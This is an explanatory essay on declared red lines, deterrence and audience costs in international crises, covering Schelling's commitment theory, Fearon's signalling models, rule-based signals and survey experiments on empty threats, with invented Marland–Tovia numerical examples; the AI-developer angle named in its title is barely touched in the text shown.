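# Public Red Lines and Commitments to Use Force: Deterrence, Escalation and the Case of AI Developers

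## What a declared red line is

In international politics, a red line is a declared limit on another party's conduct, with an explicit or implied response if that party crosses it. Governments have drawn red lines around borders, allies, cities and classes of weapon. The act that crosses the line is called its trigger. Red lines are part of a government's declaratory policy, which is what it says in advance about when it would use force. This can differ from its military plans and from what it eventually does. In the 2020s the phrase spread to artificial intelligence, where people have discussed threats of force against other countries' AI projects and developers have announced limits on their own work.

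Definitions of a red line vary slightly. In *Deterrence Warning Messages*, a guide for NATO, Michaels (2025) splits a deterrent warning into two parts: the speaker identifies an action as unacceptable and warns against it. The warning may be a threat, which refers to consequences, or only a caution, as when a government says it regards a neighbour's plans with "grave concern". A caution alone is not yet a red line, because the speaker has not tied any response to the action. Michaels also cites Bruno Tertrais, who defines red lines as statements that are mostly public, and Dan Altman, who includes lines that a state conveys tacitly or in private. A red line is declared if someone has put it into words, whether in public or in private.

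In an invented case, Marland owns a small island close to the coast of its neighbour, Tovia, which wants the island. Marland announces that it will fight if Tovian troops land there.

### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

Marland is attempting deterrence, which means persuading an adversary not to do something by threatening harmful consequences if it does. If Tovian troops were already on the beach, Marland would have to attempt compellence, which uses a threat to make an adversary do something or stop something it has begun. The American economist Thomas Schelling, who chose the term, explains in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), that the two differ in timing and in who has to make the next move. To deter, Marland prepares its defences and waits, hoping never to have to act. To compel, it usually has to start something and keep it up until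 Tovia acts, and it needs a deadline so that Tovia cannot keep putting off its withdrawal. It also has to specify what would satisfy it, because "go back" leaves open how far, whereas "do not land" needs little explanation. Schelling adds that an order to stop something already under way has some of the character of compellence, even if it sounds like a prohibition. For example, "stop building that airstrip" is harder to enforce than "do not build one".

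Whether Tovia heeds the warning depends on the threat's credibility, meaning Tovia's estimate of how likely Marland is to carry it out. That estimate depends partly on how Tovia judges Marland's resolve, or Marland's willingness to accept losses rather than give way. Tovia cannot observe resolve, so it has to guess from Marland's speeches, ships and past behaviour.

A fully credible threat can still fail if it comes without an assurance, which is a promise of restraint, including the promise not to punish a target that complies. In Schelling's example, a man with a gun says, "One more step and I shoot." This deters the other man only if he believes he won't be shot if he stops, because otherwise stopping gains him nothing.

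A little arithmetic shows how much work the assurance does. Suppose the island is worth V to Tovia and an attack by Marland would cost Tovia C. Tovia puts the probability of an attack at p if it lands and at q if it stays at home. Landing is then worth V − pC, and staying at home is worth −qC, so Tovia stays at home only if

(p − q) × C > V.

Credibility raises p and assurance keeps q low, and deterrence depends on the difference between p and q. With V at 20, C at 50, p at 0.6 and q at zero, the left side is 30, which is more than V, so Tovia does not land. If q rises to 0.3, perhaps because Marland's newspapers are calling for war regardless, the left side falls to 15 and Tovia lands, although it believes the threat as much as before. The formula may understate the danger because, as Schelling points out, an enemy who expects an attack regardless has a reason to move first, and quickly.

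In deterrence, Marland needs to do little to assure Tovia that it won't attack if Tovia complies, because every day that Tovia stays away and Marland holds its fire confirms this. Compellence is harder because Tovia has no such daily evidence and would have to withdraw first, then trust Marland not to make a second demand.

### Giving up the way out

p is high when a country's own heartland is threatened, because hardly anyone doubts that the country will defend it. Doubts arise over places that may not be worth a war. If Marland would lose more in a war than the island is worth, it would rather let the island go once the Tovians have landed, and Tovia can work this out beforehand.

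Schelling's answer was that Marland should make letting go worse for itself. He argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house, but the seller knows he would pay up to $20,000. Announcing that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, because the seller expects him to raise his offer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 would now bring his total spending to more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. At $17,000, for example, he would spend $22,000. The seller can check this, and if he prefers $16,000 to no sale, he accepts it, so the buyer gains by having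 made higher prices worse for himself.

Schelling also saw how this tactic can fail. The seller can pay the third party to release the buyer from his commitment. Or the seller may have bound himself the same morning to accept no less than $19,000, in which case there is no sale, though both men wanted one. Between states, the equivalent is a war that neither government chose. A commitment that the other side cannot see or does not understand gives up flexibility and gains nothing. Schelling also makes a passing exception for the seller who is so enraged that he withholds the house out of spite. This exception matters a good deal for threats of force, because a threat can itself increase the target's will to resist, an effect that students of coercion call provocation.

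An army can commit itself to fight by burning the bridge behind it, so that the enemy can no longer count on it to retreat. Schelling gave the American garrison in West Berlin as a modern example. Its roughly 7,000 soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths in an attack would have forced Washington to respond.

In 1956 Schelling thought that words alone could sometimes bind a government to its position. He observed that national negotiators make public statements apparently designed to arouse an opinion at home that permits no concessions. The political damage a leader then suffers for backing down later became known as audience cost. The method requires the public to learn both what its leader demanded and what he settled for. Ten years later Schelling was more doubtful and wrote that words rarely bind a government this way. He put more trust in troops on the ground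 and in solemn public acts, which a country cannot repeat for every small place without making them less convincing. He still thought words had some effect. In October 1962 President Kennedy pledged to answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba with full retaliation against the Soviet Union, and Schelling judged that merely affirming that policy must have made such a war somewhat more likely.

Myerson, in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, quotes the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten, who credited Schelling with first pointing out the strategic importance of firm commitments. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) criticizes Schelling's work on bargaining as typical of an American habit of relying on technical fixes and military power instead of political insight. The criticism has some merit here, because the house seller cares about little besides money, while a government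 under public threat must also consider its pride and its own public.

It can also be unclear whether a state's commitment depends on the situation, a distinction Franklin Weinstein (1969) drew in *The concept of a commitment in international relations*. If Marland's commitment is situational, its pledge describes its interests at the time, and nobody should expect a war if the islanders emigrate and the fishing fails. If the commitment is non-situational, Marland must fight because it gave its word, whatever the island is worth by then. Schelling uses both ideas. He calls American commitments less a policy than a prediction, and notes that in 1962 the United States turned out to be almost as committed to India as if the two had signed a treaty. Yet he describes the 1955 congressional resolution on the defence of Formosa (Taiwan) as a ritual that created an obligation beyond any that already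 existed. The two kinds of commitment differ in the reason for keeping the pledge, which its wording will not always reveal. Marland may mean its declaration as a matter of honour, while Tovia may read it as a report of current interests and wait for them to change.

### Three choices in the wording

Whoever drafts Marland's declaration has to decide who will hear it, whether it allows exceptions, and how precisely to define the trigger and, separately, the response.

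| Choice | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Public: the president gives the warning on television | Private: an ambassador gives it to Tovia's foreign minister |
| Exceptions | Unconditional: "If Tovian troops land, we will fight" | Conditional: "If Tovian troops land and the islanders ask for our help, we will fight" |
| Trigger | Precise: "any soldier above the high-water mark" | Vague: "any interference with the island" |
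| Response | Precise: "we will sink the ships that brought them" | Vague: "there will be grave consequences" |

The word "unconditional" causes confusion because every deterrent threat depends on a trigger. Marland, for example, fights only if Tovia lands. A commitment is unconditional if it is to respond whenever the trigger occurs, without exception, and conditional if it applies only when some other stated condition also holds. Schelling uses the word differently when he remarks that notice of an "unconditional intent to shoot" gives the other man no choice. He means an intent to shoot whatever the man does, so the threat lacks the assurance that the man won't be shot if he complies.

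A televised warning stakes the president's prestige, which is the main reason to think it more credible than a private one. Michaels lists the advantages of a private warning. Tovia can pull back without appearing to cave in, Marland can be more explicit about what it would do, and a leader who delivers the message in person can show by his manner that he is serious, though a poor delivery can suggest that he isn't. But privacy also makes it easier for Marland to drop the threat, and Tovia will know that.

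Exceptions give Marland a way out but weaken deterrence somewhat. Michaels argues that a defence treaty whose wording gives an ally enough room to stay at home may not deter, at least in some circumstances. A condition can still be clear enough for anyone to check, such as whether the islanders have asked for help. But sometimes the declarer alone judges whether the condition holds, as when the Eisenhower administration said that an attack on the island of Quemoy might bring an American response if it formed part of an assault on Formosa.

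An adversary can test a vague trigger in small steps. Schelling compares the process to a child told not to go in the water, who dips his feet, then stands up, then wades, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Tovia might begin with fishing boats, then build a weather station, then send policemen to guard it. A precise trigger would stop this at the line, but it creates what Michaels calls the "green light": an adversary may take anything outside the description as permitted. If only soldiers above the high-water mark count, Tovia may conclude that it is free to blockade the harbour. Broad wording avoids this problem but is harder to believe. If "interference" covers trivial acts as well as invasions, Tovia will doubt that Marland means to fight over all of them. Schelling does allow that uncertainty can help the declarer, provided the country is known for sometimes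 reacting where it need not. Michaels finds, though, that statements are often vague because policymakers themselves are unclear about what they would fight for.

A red line can have a clear trigger without a clear response. In West Berlin the line on the ground was as clear as any in the Cold War, but the Western powers never specified what they would do if Soviet troops crossed it. In Schelling's account, they were threatening to start a process that might quickly get out of hand. An open-ended response can frighten because nobody can put a limit on it. It can also sound hollow, particularly when the trigger is just as unclear. Michaels says roughly this about President Obama's warning in 2012 of "enormous consequences" if Syria moved or used chemical weapons.

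### The two probabilities

Except when a bluff succeeds, anything that makes Marland's threat more credible does so by making Marland more likely to fight once Tovia has landed. Scott Sagan (2000), writing about American threats to answer chemical or biological attacks with nuclear weapons, observed that the higher probability of retaliation is both the policy's benefit and its most serious potential danger.

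Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that without a declaration there is a 20 per cent chance that Tovia lands, and a 30 per cent chance that a landing leads to war, so the chance of war is 6 per cent. A public declaration halves the chance of a landing to 10 per cent, but with its president on record, Marland now fights in half of all cases. The chance of war falls to 5 per cent. If the declaration commits Marland so strongly that it fights in 80 per cent of cases, the chance of war rises to 8 per cent, even though landings are still half as likely as before. Marland might accept that, since the chance of losing the island without a fight drops from 14 per cent to 2 per cent. But if the declaration provokes Tovia more than it deters it, both landings and war become more likely.

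Nobody can observe these probabilities directly in a real crisis, so the evidence has to be indirect. It must establish whether a declaration lowers the chance of a challenge by a larger factor than it raises the chance of war once a challenge comes.

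## How a public threat ties the speaker's hands

Schelling noticed that a leader can bind himself by stirring up public opinion at home, but he did not work out when this would prevent a war and when it would cause one. The political scientist James Fearon addressed that question in two articles in the 1990s, and most later models of public threats start from them.

### A crisis that gets harder to leave

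Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which holding out becomes more harmful over time and the first side to quit loses. Two states want the same prize. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, which here means keeping up the confrontation in public. If either side attacks, both are at war. If one leader backs down, the other takes the prize, and the leader who backed down suffers an audience cost that is larger the longer the confrontation has lasted. Each leader knows how much a war would hurt his own side but can only guess how much it would hurt the other.

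The model depends on the assumption that the audience cost grows. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, suggests that it grows because a leader who keeps to a hard line for longer comes closer to convincing people at home and abroad of his resolve, and so gives up more by retreating.

Some invented figures show how retreat can become worse than war for a leader as a crisis continues. Suppose a war would leave Marland and Tovia each 40 points worse off than if the quarrel had never begun. A leader who retreats loses points for every day the confrontation has lasted: 4 a day for Marland's leader and 2 a day for Tovia's. On day 3, Marland's leader would lose 12 points by retreating, which is still better than a war. On day 10 he would lose 40, as much as in a war, and after that he prefers to fight. Tovia's leader does not reach the same point until day 20.

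If both leaders know all these figures, the crisis ends at once. Tovia's leader knows that Marland will never retreat after day 10. On that day he would still rather lose 20 points by retreating than 40 in a war, so he would have to give way then, and he avoids losing the 20 by giving way immediately. War becomes possible when the leaders don't know each other's figures. If Tovia would lose only 10 points in a war, its leader will not retreat after day 5, five days before Marland's leader reaches the same position, but Marland can't check this. Both leaders therefore hold out for a while. Each day without a retreat gives each leader more reason to think that the other would rather fight than quit, and once he is sure of it, he gains nothing by waiting.

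Özyurt derives the speed at which leaders give up, in a version of the game where some leaders never back down and the others may bluff. Such a bluffer will wait a little longer only if the audience cost he adds by waiting equals the chance that his rival quits in that time, multiplied by what he would gain if the rival did. His gain would be the prize, plus the audience cost he would otherwise have had to pay. It follows that state i quits at the rate

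λᵢ(t) = cⱼ / (v + cⱼt),

where v is the value of the prize, t the number of days so far, and cⱼ the daily growth of the *rival's* audience cost. With a prize worth 100, Tovia at first quits at a rate of 4 per cent a day and Marland at 2 per cent. By day 10 the rates have fallen to 2.9 and 1.7 per cent. Retreats are therefore likeliest early on, and Tovia, with the weaker audience, is the likelier to retreat. Fearon also concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. He took democracies to be the usual example and inferred that they can signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

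Fearon also found that publicly observable military strength and interests have no direct effect once a crisis has begun. This contradicts the conventional wisdom, which his companion article, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, also from 1994, describes as the belief that threats work better for the side favoured by power or interests. The explanation is that these observable factors already influence which governments enter a crisis. Everyone can see when a government has a small navy, so if it makes a public threat anyway, it probably has some hidden reason to hold out.

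A strong audience, one whose anger rises quickly, can sometimes be a disadvantage. Özyurt points out that bluffers with weak audiences quit sooner, so a state with a weak audience that has not backed down after a week looks more likely to be one that never will. This gain in reputation outweighs the weakness of the audience when the odds that a leader is stubborn exceed the value of the prize divided by the cost of war. If the prize is worth a quarter of what a war would cost, the odds must exceed one to four, a probability of 20 per cent. A strong audience may therefore be a handicap in quarrels over minor places, where a government most needs help being believed.

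### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares two ways a leader can show that he means what he says. He can tie his hands, by creating audience costs that he will suffer only if he fails to follow through, or he can sink costs, by paying beforehand for something such as a mobilisation. Sinking costs is persuasive because a leader who cared little about the island would not spend so much to appear to care. But it doesn't affect his later decision, since the money is gone whether he fights or yields. Tying hands does affect that decision, because it makes yielding worse for him.

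In the equilibria of both games (combinations of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own), leaders never bluff, meaning that they never sink a cost or create an audience cost and then give way when challenged. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although the risk of war, judged before the outcome of the crisis is known, is greater.

Tying hands brings both a higher payoff and a higher risk of war than sinking costs, because a leader incurs an audience cost only if he is challenged and backs down. A leader who sinks costs bears them even when the adversary stays at home. A leader who ties his hands incurs no audience cost if the threat works, and none if it fails and he fights. But some of the leaders who tie their hands would otherwise have let the island go, and against an adversary who was always going to land, they now fight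 a war they would have avoided.

Real signals usually combine sinking costs with tying hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, quotes Fearon as saying that there are "few examples of the pure case" of sinking costs, and cites his example of President Clinton, whose mobilisation against Haiti also created large audience costs. Mobilising also raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, included this effect in a model and found that bluffing becomes possible again. Fearon's finding that nobody bluffs therefore holds for his two pure types of signal, but perhaps not for actual mobilisation.

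### A worked example

These invented figures illustrate how the same audience cost can prevent a war with one adversary and cause one with another. Marland values fighting for the island at 50 minus the cost of the war, and giving it up at zero. Only Marland knows the cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without a declaration, Marland fights if the war would cost less than 50, which is half the time. If its president declares that any landing means war, he would lose 20 by backing down. He then fights if the war would cost less than 70, which is 70 per cent of the time, because 50 minus the cost is then better than −20.

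Tovia gains G if it lands and Marland gives way, and loses L if Marland fights. If q is the chance that Marland fights, landing pays when (1 − q)G is greater than qL, that is, when

G/L > q/(1 − q).

Raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the ratio that Tovia needs from 1 to about 2.33. How this affects the chance of war depends on which version of Tovia is facing Marland.

| Audience cost | Marland fights if Tovia lands | Tovia lands if its ratio exceeds | Chance of war, ratios spread evenly from 0 to 4 | Chance of war, all ratios above 2.5 |
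|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 1.5 | 37.5% | 60% |
| 20 | 70% | 2.33 | about 29% | 70% |

With ratios spread evenly from 0 to 4, many possible Tovias are hesitant. Three quarters of all possible Tovias would land without a declaration, and about 42 per cent land after one that carries an audience cost of 20. The declaration reduces landings by a larger factor than it raises Marland's readiness to fight, so war becomes less likely. When every ratio is above 2.5, Tovia lands as often as before, and the declaration only makes Marland fight more often.

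The middle row shows that a weak declaration may not make war less likely. At an audience cost of 10, the drop in landings exactly offsets the rise in fighting, so the chance of war is the same as with no declaration. At 5, the chance of war is slightly higher, at about 38.2 per cent. At 30, Marland would fight four times in five, and no Tovia with a ratio of 4 or less would land.

Marland's own payoffs follow the same pattern. Suppose keeping the island in peace is worth 50 to Marland. Against the hesitant mixture, a declaration with an audience cost of 20 raises Marland's average payoff from about 22 to 31. Against the determined Tovias, it lowers the payoff from 12.5 to 4.5, because Marland fights some wars it would rather have avoided and its president is disgraced in the remaining cases. A government that knew which Tovia it faced would know whether to make the declaration, but in practice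 governments often can't tell.

The example also suggests that historical evidence can make a declaration look less effective than it is. Once a declaration has stood for some years, hesitant adversaries do not challenge it, so the crises it prevents do not appear in the record. The challenges that do occur come disproportionately from determined adversaries. A historian who studied only those crises would see the declaration fail every time and lead to war in most cases, even if it had prevented more wars than it caused.

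### What the example assumes

The audience cost deters Tovia only if Tovia knows about it and believes in it. If Marland's president has bound himself but Tovia hasn't noticed, Tovia lands as often as it would have without a declaration, and he fights 70 per cent of the time when it does. Against the hesitant mixture, the chance of war is then 52.5 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent with no declaration. The evidence on whether voters impose such costs is disputed, but the example assumes that they do.

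It also assumes that the threat doesn't change how much Tovia wants the island. If the speech angers Tovians, or makes it humiliating for their leader to stay at home, the ratio of gain to loss goes up. If it rises by about 0.5 across the board, the threat no longer reduces the chance of war at all, so even mild provocation could matter a lot. The example also leaves out the possibility that Tovia's leader has already made a public promise of his own, in which case his voters might punish him for stopping.

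In the example, Marland makes its declaration regardless of what the war would cost it, so Tovia learns nothing about that cost from the declaration. In Fearon's model, leaders know their own values and choose whether to commit themselves, so their silence is informative as well as their threats. A government that usually issues warnings but doesn't this time may make a landing more likely.

Finally, the example assumes that the island cannot be shared. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, object that almost every model of signalling makes this kind of assumption, although states could in principle divide most of what they fight over, including territory. When they allow the two sides to divide the prize, a public pledge becomes a way of getting a larger share, which gives irresolute leaders a strong reason to make one too. To set himself apart,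 a resolute leader must pledge to obtain more than the other side will agree to, so war follows even though the other side now knows he is resolute.

Tarar and Leventoğlu do find that a moderate pledge can prevent war, through coercion rather than by revealing resolve. Suppose, with more invented figures, that Tovia demands part of the island's fishing grounds. An irresolute Tovia would accept as little as 30 per cent, and a resolute one would fight for anything under 50. Marland thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Tovia is resolute, and a war would leave Marland with the equivalent of 30 per cent of the grounds. If Marland offers 30 per cent, it has a 60 per cent chance of keeping 70 and a 40 per cent chance of a war that leaves it with 30, an average of 54. Offering half would avoid war but leave Marland with only 50, so it offers 30. Now suppose Tovia's leader publicly pledges not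 to accept a small share, which raises the least that even an irresolute Tovia can accept to 40 per cent. Offering 40 would give Marland an average of only 48, so it offers half and there is no war, although it knows no more about Tovia's resolve than it did before.

### Binding the signal and leaving the decision free

In Fearon's comparison, a government must choose between wasting money and risking a war. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) propose a third option. Before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute, the government commits to a rule specifying which costly action it will take at each level of resolve. It could write the rule into law or have an automated system carry it out. The rule binds only how the government signals before an attack, so if the adversary does attack, the government is still free to decide whether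 to resist.

In Sawada and colleagues' model, a defender is either resolute, and would fight if attacked, or irresolute, and would not. The challenger knows how much it wants the prize but not which kind of defender it faces. Without a rule, a resolute defender has to spend enough to make imitation unprofitable. With a rule, the irresolute defender is not allowed to imitate, so the cheapest visible action is enough to tell the two apart. To keep spending low, the rule assigns this action to whichever kind is likely to be rarer. When most defenders are likely to be resolute, the resolute defender therefore does nothing, and the irresolute one spends the money and reveals that it would not fight. Sawada and colleagues call this the reversal of meaning.

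How this compares with tying hands depends on how large an audience cost a state can create. The parameters of one of their graphs, multiplied by 100, give an example. The island is worth 300 to a resolute Marland and 80 to an irresolute one, and the two types are equally likely. Marland would win a war with probability 0.6, at a cost of 150, so fighting is worth 30 to the resolute Marland and −102 to the irresolute one. Tovia values the island at between 0 and 150, with all values equally likely, and a war would cost it 40. There is a one in three chance that Tovia values the island at more than 100, in which case it would land even if Marland were certain to resist.

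| Marland's method | Marland's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs, with no rule | 78 | 17% |
| Tying hands, with no limit on audience costs | 115 | 33% |
| Tying hands, with audience costs of at most 60 | 73 | 29% |
| A rule fixed in advance, with a cheapest signal of 10 | 100 | 17% |

The first two rows reproduce Fearon's result. An irresolute Marland that passed for a resolute one would deter two thirds of the Tovias and gain 53 on average. With no rule, the resolute Marland therefore has to spend 53 to be believed. If audience costs can reach 102, the irresolute Marland also prefers to bind itself. Marland then resists every time Tovia lands, and the chance of war doubles.

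The problem in the third row is different. An audience cost of 60 is too small either to make an irresolute Marland fight or to stop it from bluffing, which it does about two times in nine. Tovia suspects a bluff and lands more often, and sometimes Marland turns out to be resolute. A state in this position may even be worse off if it can raise its audience costs somewhat, because when all irresolute governments are bluffing anyway, larger audience costs only make backing down more painful.

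The rule in the last row brings the chance of war back to 17 per cent, the same as for ordinary sunk costs, and wastes much less money. Sawada and colleagues prove that whenever audience costs are too small to prevent bluffing, a rule of this kind gives the defender a higher payoff than tying hands and makes war less likely, whatever the probability that the defender is resolute. When large enough audience costs are available, tying hands gives the defender a higher payoff than such a rule. The proofs require technical conditions, including that very small signals are possible and that the challenger's values follow a suitable distribution, as several common ones do.

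The precedents for the proposed rule are only partial. The American DEFCON system links levels of threat to planned states of military readiness. During the Cuban missile crisis, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told the president's advisers that Moscow would notice at once if the United States lowered its alert, and that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. The alert was therefore both a signal and expensive. But officials set DEFCON levels according to danger, which they can assess from reports, whereas the proposed rule has to respond to how much the government cares about the prize, and it is hard to see who would measure that. If a leader reports his own resolve to the agency that carries out the rule, he can lie. If an algorithm works it out from public information such as polls and votes, the adversary can do the same, so the signal adds little.

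A leader would also have a strong motive to lie. In the example above, an irresolute Marland that broke the rule and spent 10 to pass for a resolute one would end up about 43 better off. The less a leader has to spend on the signal, the greater the temptation to lie, and the more the arrangement depends on courts or machines that nobody can overrule. Sawada and colleagues cite work by Schwartz and Horowitz as evidence that people see automated systems as a commitment device. They leave to future research the case in which a government can change its plan or interfere with the algorithm, as most real governments could.

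The challenger in the model also reads every signal correctly, however small. In experiments by Quek, participants found a sender who had spent a little no more credible than one who had spent nothing, and credibility rose only when the sender spent a lot. Quek's senders had not announced a rule in advance, so the experiments do not refute the proposal, but they suggest that a token expense may make no impression on an adversary who is used to judging resolve by how much a sender spends. It would be even harder for him to accept the reversed meaning of a mobilisation, as proof that his opponent will not fight.

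## Do leaders pay for empty threats?

Fearon assumes in his models that a leader who backs down from a public threat loses support at home. If voters forget the threat, or are relieved when nothing comes of it, Marland's speech doesn't make it any harder for its president to back down.

One way to check is to look at how long leaders stay in power after a crisis. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) cites a study of this by Chiozza and Goemans. Democratic leaders who won a war could expect to stay in office no longer than those who lost one, and those who gained a concession in a crisis did no better than those who stayed out, which suggests, on the face of it, that voters hardly care how a crisis ends.

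But leaders choose which threats to make and which to abandon. Kenneth Schultz pointed out in 2001 that this hides the political damage from empty threats. A leader who expects an empty threat to do serious damage avoids making one, so the retreats that actually happen are mostly those that do little. The historical record understates the damage more when leaders avoid it more carefully. The same bias arises among leaders who have already made a threat. Suppose 100 leaders have each threatened an adversary who then ignored them. Fifty would lose 5 points of approval by retreating, and the other fifty would lose 25. If 40 of the first group retreat but only 5 of the second, the average loss among those who retreat is about 7 points, although the average if all 100 retreated would be 15.

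### Assigning the retreat at random

In a survey experiment, the researcher decides whether a leader backs down. For *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz randomly assigned Americans to read different versions of a foreign crisis. In some versions the president stayed out, and in others he threatened force and then did nothing. Approval was lower when the president made the empty threat, and this difference measures the audience cost. Tomz also varied how far the president went before retreating. Adding a display of military force to a verbal threat made no measurable difference to the audience cost, but the cost was larger when the president retreated after fighting had begun. This fits poorly with Fearon's war of attrition model, in which the audience cost has to grow during the confrontation, before any fighting.

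Trager and Vavreck varied the president's words instead. Their first experiment, with 10,400 Americans, ran after the November 2006 congressional elections. Each person read that a foreign government had massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbour. Depending on the version, the president then announced that the United States would stay out, that it would "not tolerate" an invasion, or that its military would protect the smaller country. In every version, the invasion went ahead and the president did nothing.

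| What the president had said | Approve | Neither | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | 40% | 34% | 25% |
| The US will not tolerate this | 25% | 29% | 46% |
| The US military will protect the smaller country | 16% | 23% | 61% |

Backing down from the vague threat lowered the president's approval by about 15 points, and backing down from the specific one lowered it by 24. With samples of this size, the margins of error are about 4 or 5 points either way, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Presidents can therefore make retreat more politically damaging, even before using force, by making their threats more specific.

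A leader whose threat has failed must choose between retreat and war, so Trager and Vavreck ran a second experiment, with 2,500 people in October 2008, that included war. In some scenarios, the president went to war as he had threatened, and 4,000 American soldiers died.

| Outcome | Approve |
|---|---|
| The president stays out | 35% |
| He threatens, then backs down | 24% |
| He threatens, fights and fails | 40% |
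| He threatens, fights and succeeds | 55% |

In the experiment, a president who had promised to protect the smaller country did 16 points better if he fought and lost than if he stayed out of the war. This is the strongest experimental support for Fearon's claim that audience costs can become large enough to make a leader fight. It doesn't imply that the public wants the war. As Trager and Vavreck point out, people may prefer peace on the eve of a war and still think less of a president who keeps the peace by breaking his word.

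The threat probably doesn't account for all 16 points. Respondents rated a lost war at least as highly as staying out, which suggests that many wanted the president to act regardless of what he had said. No version had him fight without a prior threat. If a president who did so had also scored 40 per cent after a defeat, fighting would already have earned him 5 points more than staying out, and the threat would have added the other 11.

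Respondents judged an empty threat about equally harshly whichever party the president belonged to, but party affected how they judged wars. After a lost war, 53 per cent disapproved of a Republican president and 34 per cent of a Democrat. Trager and Vavreck argue that voters expect Democrats to be reluctant to fight, so when one does, they infer that the war was necessary. Among independents, the gap reversed when the president stayed out, with 65 per cent disapproving of a Democrat and 23 per cent of a Republican. Only 47 independents read those versions, so the exact figures are unreliable. If the pattern is real, though, a Democratic president's threat should be somewhat more credible, because he has less to fear at home from a war that goes badly.

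*Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) tested whether partisan loyalty had become strong enough to protect a president from his own supporters' disapproval. It used threats by President Trump and found that punishment for going back on them did not follow party lines.

All these respondents read a short, clear story and gave their verdict immediately. In a real crisis, the opposition and the press would argue for weeks about what the president had promised and whether he had broken that promise. Trager and Vavreck accept that a president would have less precise control over the political damage than their figures suggest. The experiments show that Americans dislike an empty threat when they are told about it, but not how often voters would notice one or remember it at the next election.

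### Explaining a retreat

A president who backs down can also explain why. In one version of Trager and Vavreck's experiment, he said that using force was not in the national interest at that time and that he would rely on diplomatic pressure instead, but this did not reduce the audience cost. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) had the president say that new information had changed his mind, and people punished him less. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) found the same effect.

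These results are compatible if voters distinguish between a reason the president could have thought of before he spoke and a fact he learned afterwards. The president in Trager and Vavreck's study offered no new fact. But voters usually can't check what a president has learned from secret intelligence, so he may be able to claim new information whenever he needs it. An adversary who realises this will expect the president to have an excuse for backing down, so the threat will deter less, even if voters would severely punish an unexplained retreat.

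Levy and colleagues also tested the opposite case, in which a president promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. He lost support for this too, although less than for abandoning a threat. Voters therefore seem to care about consistency itself, and a leader can put some domestic approval at risk by giving an assurance, as he can by making a threat. The smaller penalty suggests that an assurance would bind him less than a threat.

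### What the voters are punishing

Earlier experiments compared a president who threatens force and then backs down with one who stays out. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that this comparison combines two reasons for disapproval. Some people disapprove because the president broke his word, which is the audience cost of the theory. Others disapprove because he threatened force at all, which they call a belligerence cost. Kertzer and Brutger conclude that the usual experiment may overstate how much people care about inconsistency.

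Only one of these two penalties gives a leader a reason to carry out a threat. If 10 points of the 24-point gap in Trager and Vavreck's first experiment came from people who disliked the threat itself, the president would lose those 10 points by making the threat, and going to war wouldn't win them back. Only the other 14 points would give him a reason to follow through.

How much a public threat commits a leader also depends on who his supporters are. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Nomikos 2019) cites Kertzer and Brutger's finding that liberals care less about inconsistency than conservatives do. A president who relies on liberal votes may therefore find it harder to commit himself by making a public threat.

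Nomikos doubts that inconsistency matters much even on average. In *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), he and Nicholas Sambanis argue that people mostly judge a leader's competence, meaning whether he gets the result they wanted or expected. The usual story leaves out why the president backed down and whether a war would have succeeded, so respondents have to guess. If they guess that he blundered, their disapproval looks like punishment for a broken promise. When Nomikos and Sambanis measured perceived incompetence and inconsistency separately, incompetence accounted for a 28 per cent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. The audience cost also changed when they told respondents what the president's military advisers expected. People who believed that intervention would succeed thought less of a president who stayed out, so the gap in approval between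 him and one who threatened and retreated was smaller.

Nomikos and Sambanis then gave some of their American respondents the same story about a foreign leader, and they disapproved of his empty threat too. Nomikos takes this as evidence that people simply dislike inconsistent politicians, since people who punish empty threats to protect their own country's reputation should not mind a foreigner's. The test isn't conclusive, because an American can think that a foreign president has let his own country down. And a threat may tie a leader's hands whatever voters' reasons for disapproving, provided that they would have disapproved less without the threat.

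Nomikos's point about competence is more damaging to the theory. If voters mainly want a good result, a leader who threatens a war they don't want can drop the threat without being punished. In 2019, for example, a poll found that only 12 per cent of Americans would support a pre-emptive attack on Iran, and Nomikos concludes that voters would not have punished President Trump for failing to carry out a threat. If so, a public threat would bind a leader most when his voters already favour fighting, which is when he least needs the threat to make himself credible.

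### Looking for the fear of punishment

Researchers can use archives to get around the selection problem, because leaders' fear of audience costs can leave traces even if no leader ever incurs them. If audience costs matter, the records should show some leaders telling their advisers that they could not back down because of what they had said in public, and some adversaries noticing this and giving way.

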